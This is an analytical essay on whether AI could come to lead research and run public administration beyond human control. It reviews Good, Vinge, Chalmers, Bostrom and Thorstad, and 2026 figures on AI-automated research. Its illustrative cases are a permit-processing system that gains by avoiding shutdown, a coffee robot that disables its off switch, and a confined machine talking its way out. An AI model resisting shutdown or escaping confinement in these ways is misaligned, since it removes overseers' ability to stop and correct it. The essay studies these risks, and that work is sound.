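# Could AI take over the lead in technological development and leave public administration beyond human control?

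## The argument in five steps and the terms it uses

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence drives technological change too fast for people to predict or direct. Most writing on it concerns research, including I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine cleverer than any person could design a still cleverer one. A broader version of the idea includes government. If AI systems came to lead technological development, and public bodies ran on the same kind of systems, people might permanently lose control of both.

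The argument centres on frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. A model on its own turns an input into an output, such as a question into an answer. An AI agent is a model combined with software that lets it pursue a task over many steps, choosing each action based on the result of the last. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent assigned to fix a physics simulation that keeps failing on a supercomputer. The agent reads the error logs, changes the settings and resubmits the job itself, whereas a chatbot could only suggest changes. The agent may get the job to finish by accepting a cruder calculation than the scientists wanted.

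Public administration is the part of government that applies laws and policies to particular people. It includes tax offices, benefit agencies, licensing authorities and planning departments. For example, when a woman with arthritis asks her council for a disabled parking permit, an official checks her form and her doctor's letter against the eligibility rules, grants or refuses the permit, and writes to her with the reasons and how to appeal. Much of what a state does for or to its citizens consists of small decisions like this one.

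### The five claims and how they depend on each other

1. AI systems come to do most technological research, and then to direct it.
2. Progress outruns the pace at which people work and decide.
3. People can no longer judge the results or steer what comes next.
4. Governments hand their administration to the same kind of systems.
5. Nobody can in practice undo the transfer.

The claim about speed depends on only half of the claim about research, that AI systems do the work. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use "intelligence explosion" to mean an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that fits years of advances into months or less. AI systems enlarge the research workforce, the larger workforce builds better AI systems, and those enlarge the workforce again. This loop doesn't require AI systems to choose the goals. People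 could still set every research direction while AI systems wrote all the code and ran all the experiments.

The human part would then be the slowest part. Anthropic has described a possible future in which people still set the direction and a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* links this scenario to Amdahl's law, the rule that the steps that haven't been sped up limit the speed of the whole process. A developer competing with others has a reason to shorten or drop the human steps, and this is the most likely way for AI systems to move from doing research to directing it. The pressure is commercial, so a company or a regulator could resist it.

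Fast AI progress is a problem only if whatever has to keep up with it is slower. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) says AI capabilities might outpace technical safety research, deliberation inside the company, and society's ability to understand and respond. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write the comparison as an inequality, τ_AI < τ_response, where τ_AI is the typical interval between significant new capabilities reaching deployment and τ_response is the time people need to assess them and put an adequate response in place. If a developer releases a much stronger system every three months and a proper assessment takes five, a single team of assessors falls further behind with each release. But the inequality does not show that control has failed, because existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or the developer may hold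 back the release until the assessors finish. AI systems may also speed up the assessment, a possibility that Chan and colleagues allow for.

People could lose the ability to judge research even if progress does not accelerate. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that AI could produce more than people can review long before it produces anything experts cannot understand. Chan and colleagues add that people who take less part in the research may lose both the chance to find faults and the expertise to fix them.

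Governments could hand administration over to AI whether or not AI takes the lead in research. A council could automate parking permits with a system that is cheap and right often enough, even if it is not superhuman. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how people could permanently lose control without a catastrophe or a sudden jump in capability. In their account, institutions transfer authority to AI systems, people's real influence erodes, and the means of restoring it then disappear. Theories of gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence through many small replacements of people by AI, describe a similar process. Conversely, research could escape human control while human officials still issued every permit and tax bill.

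Rejecting the intelligence explosion therefore does not remove the worry about government. The two parts of the argument still reinforce each other, because a government that cannot judge the systems it runs on is less likely to notice when they go wrong and is badly placed to replace them. Chan and colleagues add that automating key state functions could reduce the human cooperation that anyone needs to seize or consolidate power.

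A gap in expertise does not in itself mean a loss of control, however. Caputo (2025) observes in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* that administrative law already governs agencies that know more about their fields than the legislatures that create them and the courts that oversee them, and that may drift from their original goals. Its rules cover when a legislature may delegate, what it may delegate, and which processes keep the agency to its purpose. Nobody knows yet how well such rules would carry over to AI systems.

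### Leading research and carrying it out

Leading technological development means choosing research directions and judging results, while execution means carrying out tasks that people have set. A chemist who decides which compounds her assistants should test and then judges their findings leads the work, even if she runs none of the tests herself.

Developers sometimes use "lead" more loosely. Bodkin and colleagues quote the definition Anthropic uses to count the research work that its model Claude "leads": "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask", while a human supervises, corrects the course and approves the outputs. In the stricter sense, this is highly independent execution, because a person makes the request and judges the result. *When AI Builds AI*, a publication of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a disagreement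 that this ambiguity helps to explain. Some observers of AI-assisted research see the beginnings of a self-improvement loop, while others see tools inside human-driven workflows, about as remarkable as the switch from paper to spreadsheets. Both groups could be describing the same laboratory, and counting how much of the code AI wrote would not show which is right.

Leadership can also pass to a machine without anyone deciding to hand it over. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and the initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI and argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even where managers give final approval. For example, a research director might pick one of five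 experiments each week from a list that an AI system drew up. She makes the choice, but whether she still leads depends on whether she would notice that the list left out a better experiment.

### Formal and effective control

Formal control is the legal right to direct a system or shut it down. An organisation can keep this right long after it has lost effective control, which is the practical ability to understand, change and stop what the system does.

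Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They separate whoever sets the goals from the system that carries them out, and they give four conditions for control:

- People must be able to set goals and to reset them later.
- The system needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.
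- It needs enough capacity to cope with whatever disturbs it.
- The goals of its parts must agree well enough with the overall goal.

A council with an automated permit office could fail on any of these. Perhaps nobody on the staff knows how to change the eligibility rules in the software, or complaints go to an inbox that no one reads. A flood of machine-written applications may overwhelm the checks, or the system may close cases quickly when the council wanted them closed correctly. The software hasn't taken control in any of these situations. Chin and colleagues argue more generally that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

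Writers disagree about how much understanding effective control requires. Bodkin and colleagues hold that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless. They propose audits in which the staff responsible for a piece of research explain it to independent examiners, without AI help, and pause the work if they cannot. Sienicki and Sienicki ask for less. They hold that people need not approve every action or understand every component, as long as monitoring, limits on permissions and tested procedures for intervening actually constrain the system. The two positions are closer than they sound, because the audits would test whether staff understand the design, the behaviour of the code and the process that produced it. Staff would not have to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, which nobody in the industry can fully do.

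An official in charge of automated permits could meet such a standard without knowing any machine learning. She would need to know which rules the system applies, notice when it departs from them, and have another way to issue permits while it is off. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how an organisation may keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it but still find it hard to intervene, because essential services depend on the system and no workable alternative exists.

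### Three senses of "irreversible"

Suppose the permit system has gone wrong and the council wants human officials to make the decisions again. This may be physically impossible because the only records of past decisions are gone and cannot be recreated. It may be possible but too slow and expensive. The records survive, but hiring and training new staff would take two years and more money than the council has, and applicants would have to wait all that time. Or it may be possible and affordable, but nobody is left who is able and willing to do it. The officials who knew the work have retired without teaching anyone, and the people with the power to order a change see no need for it or benefit from the current system.

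Practical irreversibility is a loss of control that nobody has realistic means to undo, even if undoing it remains legally and physically possible. Undoing it may cost too much, or there may be no people both able and willing to do it. A bigger budget or a cheaper method can deal with the cost, but neither helps much where the people in charge prefer the arrangement that others want to end.

Definitions of "loss of control" in AI policy differ on whether the loss has to last. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes two of them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which could include a brief loss. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reserves the term for systems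 outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compared a wider range of definitions and found no common one. People who agree on the facts of an incident can therefore disagree about whether it was a loss of control.

Sienicki and Sienicki use an even stricter definition. They consider humanity permanently disempowered only if it loses meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and permanently lacks realistic means of restoring that influence. This could happen even if people remained numerous and prosperous. Dependence on AI, temporary delegation and finite interruptions of control do not meet the definition. It also distinguishes how much influence people have at a given moment from the probability that they will avoid losing it forever, since a society may have little influence today but good prospects of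 regaining it.

The claim that nobody can undo the transfer is the hardest of the five to establish, because it requires explaining why every realistic way of reversing it will keep failing. A failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that the loss of control is permanent. A permit office that stays broken for ten years is good evidence of how cost and lost skills delay repair in one organisation, but extending that conclusion to humanity as a whole requires a separate argument.

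### Four questions for any case

The five claims are too general to check directly against events, but four narrower questions make the check possible: who does the work, who sets its goals, who can stop it, and what it would take to restore human control.

The question about work is who carries it out. Often AI systems will do most of it, but that does little to settle whether humans are in control. The person who sets the goals is someone who could choose a different aim and whose choice would change what the system does. To stop a system, a person must be able to see the problem, have the authority to act, and have something to fall back on afterwards. The question about restoration is how much money, time and skill it would take, and who would have to agree to it.

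It needs to be clear who has control and who has lost it because, as Chin and colleagues stress, control is relative. One group may control a situation in which another has lost control, and a loss at a lower level does not necessarily carry over to a higher one. For example, the firm that supplies the permit software may be able to stop it when the council cannot, and the council may be able to when the applicant cannot.

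In a hypothetical case, the software drafts four hundred permit decisions a day and one official signs them all. People still set the goals, because councillors write the eligibility rules, but only the supplier can switch the system off. Five people who used to decide the cases by hand still work nearby, so restoring human decisions would take perhaps a few weeks. If they retired and nobody replaced them, it would take much longer, even though the software, the law and the signature on the letters would stay the same.

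## Good, Vinge and Bostrom: the original case for machine leadership

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument that machines will come to lead research. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) began by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. He defined this as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind, so Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

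Much of Good's argument follows from his definition. A machine that beats people at every intellectual activity must also beat them at design, choosing research directions and judging results. But the definition doesn't show that anyone will build such a machine, although Good thought it more likely than not that someone would in the twentieth century. Greater ability also doesn't bring authority with it, since a laboratory director may employ chemists cleverer than she is and still decide what they work on.

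In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) predicted that once a machine could design a better machine, people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. By 1965 he expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and he declined to guess what principles they would use.

Good's remark about the last invention holds only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, kept these words when he quoted the passage. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, ended his quotation just before them. To meet this condition, the machine must know how people could control it and tell them truthfully. People who cannot check its advice would be relying on the docility they wanted to secure. In Good's picture, the machines do the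 work, and people start by giving them the aim of serving human beings. Whether people could stop the machines later depends largely on how well that first step went.

### Vinge and the end of the human era

Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought that Good had not followed his own argument to its most disturbing consequence, which was that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Because enthusiasts had been promising AI "in thirty years" for thirty years, he also gave dates, writing that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

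Vinge based the dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Chalmers considers this a poor guide because he thinks finding the right algorithms was the harder problem. Vinge himself wrote that, if he were wrong, hardware improvement would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware, and people would be left with very powerful computers that never "woke up". In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005), he presents the singularity as one of several scenarios and calls it "a little extreme".

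Vinge argued separately that people could not prevent or contain the change, and this argument has held up better than his forecast. He considered three ways of keeping control and rejected each.

Vinge argued that a legal ban would fail because automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a country that banned it would only ensure that someone else got it first. This assumes that whoever builds the machine gets the advantage. If the builder cannot control the machine, building it is worth much less, and rivals have a reason to agree on a ban. Vinge did not consider that reason.

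Vinge argues that physical confinement would fail because the machine would think much faster than its captors. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. While a captor hesitated for one minute, the prisoner would have almost two years to work out what to say next, and sooner or later some piece of "helpful advice" would lead to release. Chalmers reaches a similar conclusion because a confined system is useful only if people can observe it, and whatever they observe can influence them. He still recommends confinement for early systems, which might not be clever enough to exploit that influence.

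Vinge's third option was to build rules of conduct into the machine. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make it clearly less capable than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous version. This is an empirical claim, and he offered no measurements to support it. If a safe system sold nearly as well as an unsafe one, or if customers preferred it, the argument would be much weaker.

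### Chalmers's premises and what could stop them

Chalmers rewrote the argument so that a critic would have to say which part was false. His version has three premises:

1. There will be AI, a system at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

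The premises are that, "absent defeaters", AI will arrive within centuries and each later step will follow within decades. A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. It follows that, absent defeaters, there will be AI++.

For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. The second premise depends on how AI arrives. If the first AI is an exact copy of a human brain, better copying would not lead to anything cleverer. A system produced by a learning algorithm probably would lead to something cleverer, because engineers could improve the algorithm or train the system for longer.

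The third premise is Good's argument, and it depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Small departures from this greatly change the outcome. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, intelligence rises more than a hundredfold after 49 generations. If the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above the starting level. In both cases machines design better machines, as Good described, but only the first leads to an intelligence explosion.

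Chalmers replies that the thesis only has to hold for one type of system, over enough generations to reach superintelligence. He adds that the machine does not need general intelligence. A capacity such as programming could amplify itself, and the explosion would then spread to any other ability that correlates with it. He considers it a substantive open question whether the ability to do science or to win a war correlates with programming ability.

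The defeaters Chalmers allows include disasters and resource shortages, but he thinks the most likely ones are motivational. People might not want to build such systems, or might actively prevent others from doing so. AI+ systems might decline to create successors because their designers made them that way or because they saw successors as a threat. Chalmers doubts that active prevention could succeed indefinitely, but he doesn't rule it out. His conclusion is therefore compatible with people staying in charge and choosing to stop, whereas Vinge wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will.

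### From superior ability to lost control

Even an intelligence explosion would not by itself take control away from people. In *Intelligence Explosion*, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) argue that one could destroy everything people value if uncontrolled, but would benefit humanity enormously if controlled. To conclude that highly capable AI systems would take control, the takeover literature adds one claim about the goals these systems would have and another about what they could obtain.

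In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to acquire resources, keep its goal unchanged and avoid being switched off. His example was a chess-playing robot, which cannot win games while it is off and may win more with extra computers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the claim in *Superintelligence* (2014) under the name instrumental convergence, meaning that systems with very different final goals would share many intermediate ones. He combined it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal, so greater intelligence would not make a system kinder. Neither claim requires a system to be hostile to people, and the Singularity Institute, an early research group on the subject, saw the danger in the possibility that an AI system may have other uses for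 the scarce resources people need to survive.

Suppose a planning system earns one point for every parking permit it processes correctly this year. Its expected score is 100,000 points if it runs until December and 50,000 if someone switches it off in June. Plans that keep it running therefore score higher, even though its objective does not include survival.

This reasoning applies only to a system that chooses its actions by comparing their long-term consequences, which a program that applies fixed rules to each form does not do. The system must also know about its off switch and be able to affect whether anyone uses it. Its objective must leave out something people care about, in this case their ability to stop it. Omohundro claimed that the tendencies he described would appear unless designers counteracted them, and he accepted that designers could do so.

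Chalmers traces the orthogonality thesis to David Hume, who held that reason does not determine a person's ends, and contrasts it with Immanuel Kant's view that a fully rational being would also be moral. If Kant was right and intelligence brings rationality with it, an intelligence explosion might also produce a "morality explosion". Chalmers leans towards Hume but is not certain. The disagreement matters less for the question of control, because a machine that rejected its instructions on moral grounds would also be outside its owners' control.

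A system that wants resources is dangerous only if it can get them. Bostrom thought that the first superintelligent system might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let it dominate the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to his book, lists the six abilities that would matter most: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and earning money. A system need not begin with all six, because one that is very good at AI research might build the others for itself. This assumes that skill at making AI brings other skills with it, which Chalmers left open.

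The advantage also depends on timing. If the leading developer is six months ahead and its system goes from human level to far beyond in a week, that transition ends before the nearest rival's begins. If the transition takes ten years, the rival reaches each stage six months after the leader, and governments and other AI systems have time to respond. *Superintelligence FAQ* describes a slow case in which, for fifty years after machines reach the average human level, some people are still smarter than the machines and can test them and build institutions around them. Bostrom considered an increase over minutes to days, or over months to a few years, much more likely than one over decades. The argument for a single dominant system therefore depends on growth being rapid. If growth is slow, the argument that humans will lose control needs another basis, such as gradual disempowerment.

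### Thorstad's objections to rapid growth

Bostrom described the growth of a system's intelligence with the formula dI/dt = O/R. The rate of increase equals optimisation power (O), the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, divided by recalcitrance (R), the effort that each further unit of improvement takes.

The pattern of growth depends on how O and R change as intelligence, I, rises. Suppose the system does its own research, so that O grows in proportion to I. If R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time. If R rises in proportion to I, the two effects cancel and growth is linear. If R falls in inverse proportion to I, then dI/dt = kI² and growth is hyperbolic, so the formula gives infinite intelligence at a finite date. David Thorstad (2024) reports in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that, in Bostrom's version, intelligence doubles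 in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. But he denies that anyone has given good reasons to expect growth like this. As an example of how such curves mislead, he cites world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known model published in 1960 fitted the trend with a hyperbola, under which population would become infinite in 2026, but growth slowed.

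Thorstad argues that sustained growth of this kind is so unusual that claiming it requires correspondingly strong evidence, and that showing it is physically possible is not enough. This is a fair objection to Bostrom's faster scenarios, but Chalmers makes a more modest claim, which needs less evidence. Thorstad notes that even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, which he considers too slow for what most authors mean by an explosion. Twenty years still fits Chalmers's "within decades", and it may be too short for a legislature to work out what has changed.

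*Good ideas become harder to find* because researchers make the easy discoveries first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold, and chipmakers kept doubling the density of their circuits only by increasing research spending fast enough to compensate. Thorstad argues that the problems themselves get harder, so machine researchers would face the same difficulty.

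The best reply is that, even if all of this is true, the number of researchers would also be growing. Suppose each doubling of AI capability makes the next doubling take three times as much research effort. If it also gives the developer four times as much effort, from more and better AI researchers, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last. If it gives only twice as much, each takes one and a half times as long. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. Thorstad notes that several models favourable to the hypothesis already include this effect, and economists have tried to estimate whether research effort would grow faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. His objection shows that acceleration is not guaranteed, but does not rule it out.

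*Bottlenecks.* By Amdahl's law, if nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth cannot speed up at all, the whole process runs only ten times faster. Thorstad suggests that mining materials, building factories and generating power could be such bottlenecks. The objection is strong against a speedup of many orders of magnitude. But a tenfold speedup would still fit ten years of research into one, and a safety regulator or a parliamentary committee would struggle to keep up. AI systems might also find ways around a bottleneck, for example by designing algorithms that need fewer chips, though they may not always succeed.

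Thorstad expects every route to better AI to eventually meet limits like those facing chipmakers. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times the diameter of an atom, denser chips risk overheating, and new factories cost billions of dollars. Chalmers had already agreed that limits exist, but wrote that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the highest intelligence that physics allows. A limit far above human intelligence would end an intelligence explosion, but it would not keep people in control. Thorstad's stronger point is that growth may slow well before it reaches any limit, because companies need time to find new materials or methods.

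*Performance lags behind computing power.* Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, which found that computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. He adds that if intelligence had grown in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, and that anyone who believes this should explain what they mean by "intelligent".

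The answer depends partly on how people measure performance. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one in expected score, and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one. A player whose rating rises by the same number of points each year therefore improves linearly in rating but exponentially in odds. This doesn't establish that intelligence is exploding, because a defender of that claim would still have to explain why odds are the better measure. Chalmers concedes that his argument can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another. The practical question is what each improvement lets a system do and, for control, whether people can still check and correct the result.

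Thorstad also criticizes Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis, which is weak. Chalmers observes that Alan Turing was only relatively slightly better at design than an average human, yet Turing could design a computer and the average human could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. The example also conflates intelligence with design skill, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Chalmers can say that he needs the thesis only over a limited range, but the Turing example doesn't establish it there either.

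Thorstad's argument is strongest against a sudden rise to vastly superhuman ability, and so against the decisive strategic advantage that depends on it. It is much weaker against the first of the five claims, that AI systems will come to do most research and then direct it. Systems only somewhat better than human researchers, but cheaper and available in large numbers, could take over the choice of experiments without an intelligence explosion.

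### LeCun on self-preservation

Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, objects to the claim about motives. In a 2019 article, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not bring a drive to survive or dominate. Humans evolved these drives because they helped our ancestors survive and compete for rank in social groups. AI systems do not evolve through a struggle for survival, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

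The best-known reply comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who debated LeCun online that year. A robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee has no instinct for survival, but it cannot fetch the coffee if someone has switched it off. If it can disable the switch, doing so is part of its best plan. The point is the same as in the parking permit example. Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments did not depend on the idea LeCun had refuted, that machines would inherit an animal's fear of death.

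LeCun answered that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. The robot would have no reason to stay on once it had delivered the coffee, and designers could add terms to its objective that forbade harm or made it accept shutdown. Omohundro had allowed for such countermeasures, so the remaining disagreement is about whether designers can specify the safeguards well enough and whether the finished system will have the goals they specified.

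Chalmers notes that designers who program a system directly can give it the objective they want, but when a system learns, they control only the starting point, the algorithm and the training, and do not directly control the final state. They can reward a system for accepting shutdown, but they then have to test whether it will also do so in situations unlike those in training. Developers build the most capable current systems through learning, so LeCun's assurance that people will set the goals depends on tests and restraint as well as good sense. Vinge worried that a competitor would leave out safeguards because they made the product worse, and LeCun's argument about evolution does not address that.

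### What the texts say about government

Good wrote more about government than his successors did, though much of it reads as half a joke. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) expected suitably motivated machines to make useful political and economic suggestions, which he thought they would need to do to compensate for the overpopulation and unemployment they had caused. He wanted there eventually to be only one such "oracle", under United Nations control, so that rival machines would not come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, the two machines might meet at a summit and decide to merge, which he called a possible route to world government. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

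In Good's account, machines give advice and others act on it. He did not say how the United Nations would keep control of an oracle cleverer than all its delegates, or who could refuse a suggestion that nobody could assess. He remarked that the suggestions would carry more weight if they came in "impressive status-acquiring boxes". That may be his best observation about administration, because it describes officials deferring to a machine for reasons other than its being right.

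Vinge mentioned governments mainly to say that their laws could not stop the singularity. He recommended software to help groups of people work together, but warned in passing that in politics it would simply enforce the power of whoever made the rules. His warning is about rulers who use machines, and it applies even if the machines are not superhuman. Chalmers's main remark about governments is in a footnote. When he discussed his argument with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

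Later writers paid more attention to policy. *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* calls for a broad political movement to regulate the goals of such machines, so that they do not reverse the trend towards social equality. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, ask which considerations should carry extra weight in long-term AI policy. Both papers treat government mainly as a maker of rules about AI, rather than as a user of AI to assess taxes or decide benefit claims.

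Good's argument does not extend to public administration, because the feedback loop is missing. A machine that designs better machines makes its successors better at design, but software that assesses taxes well does not produce better tax software. The claim that governments will hand their administration to AI therefore needs evidence about budgets, staff and political choices, which Good, Vinge and Bostrom do not provide.

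In the takeover literature, people cannot take back control because a very capable system has reasons to stop them and the power to do so. Most software in a benefit office has neither. The obstacles to removing this software, such as cost and lost skills, come from people and institutions, and Bostrom's argument gives no reason to think they are permanent.

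## How much AI research AI systems led in 2026

I. J. Good expected machines to take over the design of machines. By 2026, companies that build AI systems had begun to publish figures on how much of that work their systems did. At Anthropic and OpenAI, AI systems carried out a large and fast-growing share of the research. Both companies said people still chose the research directions, and an outside group that spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic found that human researchers were in control there.

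### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI divided the research of a frontier developer into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI systems automate it. It based the list on a literature review and brainstorming, and called the list a first attempt.

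Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes how Anthropic used the scale. Level 0 means no AI involvement. At level 3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", though a person still makes the request and approves the result. At level 5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the system would find a problem, decide how to address it, and build, test and deploy a solution, all without human involvement.

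Suppose a training run keeps crashing. At level 3, an engineer tells Claude which logs to read, asks it to rewrite one function, looks at the result and decides what to try next. At level 4, she asks it to find and fix the cause, and she checks the fix before it goes in. At level 5, the system detects and fixes the crash, possibly without her ever hearing about it.

In August 2026 Claude "led" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, and Anthropic found no area at level 5. People therefore still closely directed roughly two thirds of the work.

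A person who sets every task for an AI system still leads less of the research as the tasks become broader. An engineer who asks the system to repair one training run has set the goal, but a manager who asks for "a better model by spring" has left most of the choices to the system.

Another problem is that Anthropic's own models made the ratings, using Slack messages and other internal records. Such records leave out whatever staff did not write down. If a researcher realises on the way home that an experiment is pointless and drops it, there may be no record of her most useful decision that week. The index could therefore understate the human part, but it could also overstate it if staff write at length about their own work and hardly mention what they hand over to AI.

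The index can also rise quickly when each task has changed only slightly, because it counts tasks that cross a threshold. If Claude improves a little and staff stop intervening at one last checkpoint, many tasks can move from level 3 to level 4 within a few months. The same could happen later between levels 4 and 5, with greater consequences for human control.

### From lines of code to research output

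Anthropic's earlier figures were about code. Nolan (2026) reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's working software. A headline in The Decoder put the share at over 90 per cent. Either figure could be true even if people decided what every program should do.

The Decoder also reported that Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code on average in the second quarter of 2026. In a note published in July, METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier AI models, estimated what this might mean for research. Its simplest model is a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula for combining inputs into one output. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time coding and their code output grows by a factor of M, their overall output grows by a factor of M^β. With β at one half and M at 8, overall output grows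 by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. METR got between 2.3 and 2.7 when it assumed that AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code.

These figures assume that a line of new code is worth as much as a line of old code. METR gives several reasons to doubt this, including that AI systems may write more verbose code. If Claude used twice as many lines for the same job, the true increase in code would be fourfold and the gain to researchers twofold. But the calculation also assumes that AI helps only with code, so the real gain could be higher.

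More code also means more to check. Human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and the company calls this a textbook case of Amdahl's law. Reviewing less would be the quickest way to ease the bottleneck.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It says people still decide the goals of its research, which findings deserve more work, and when to scale up, pause or release a system.

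The post supports this with figures on agent use. At the start of the year the median researcher, ranked by agent use, used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August that researcher was running more than $600 worth of agents a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, and each of the heaviest tenth of users was running more than $7,000 worth. For every eight-hour day of human work, the research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work, including any time agents spent on dead ends. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

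OpenAI also looked at whether the agents succeeded, using another AI system to classify the outcomes and leaving out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This share doesn't include failed tasks, so agents working alone did worse than it may suggest. For example, if agents had succeeded at 60 of 100 such tasks, they would have completed fewer than 30 without help.

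The most useful evidence on leadership is OpenAI's breakdown of what the agents wrote, which uses Epoch AI's six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Every category grew between January and August. Research and infrastructure code was the largest in January, and technical help and the monitoring of runs rose notably. High-level planning remained a very small share of the output.

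This fits OpenAI's statement that people set the priorities, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the breakdown counts tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, and planning takes very few of them. An agent might need a hundred thousand tokens to program an experiment and twenty to recommend it over the alternatives. To learn who leads, OpenAI would have to count how often researchers follow such recommendations and how often they would have chosen something else without them.

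### Problems with a score and problems without one

AI systems have improved quickly on benchmarks that test whether they can carry out research someone else designed. In CORE-Bench, for example, a model must reproduce the results of a published paper using its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that such tests may not reflect how far real research is automated. It proposes tracking other signs, such as the capital share of research spending, which should rise if a developer spends more on computing and relatively less on staff.

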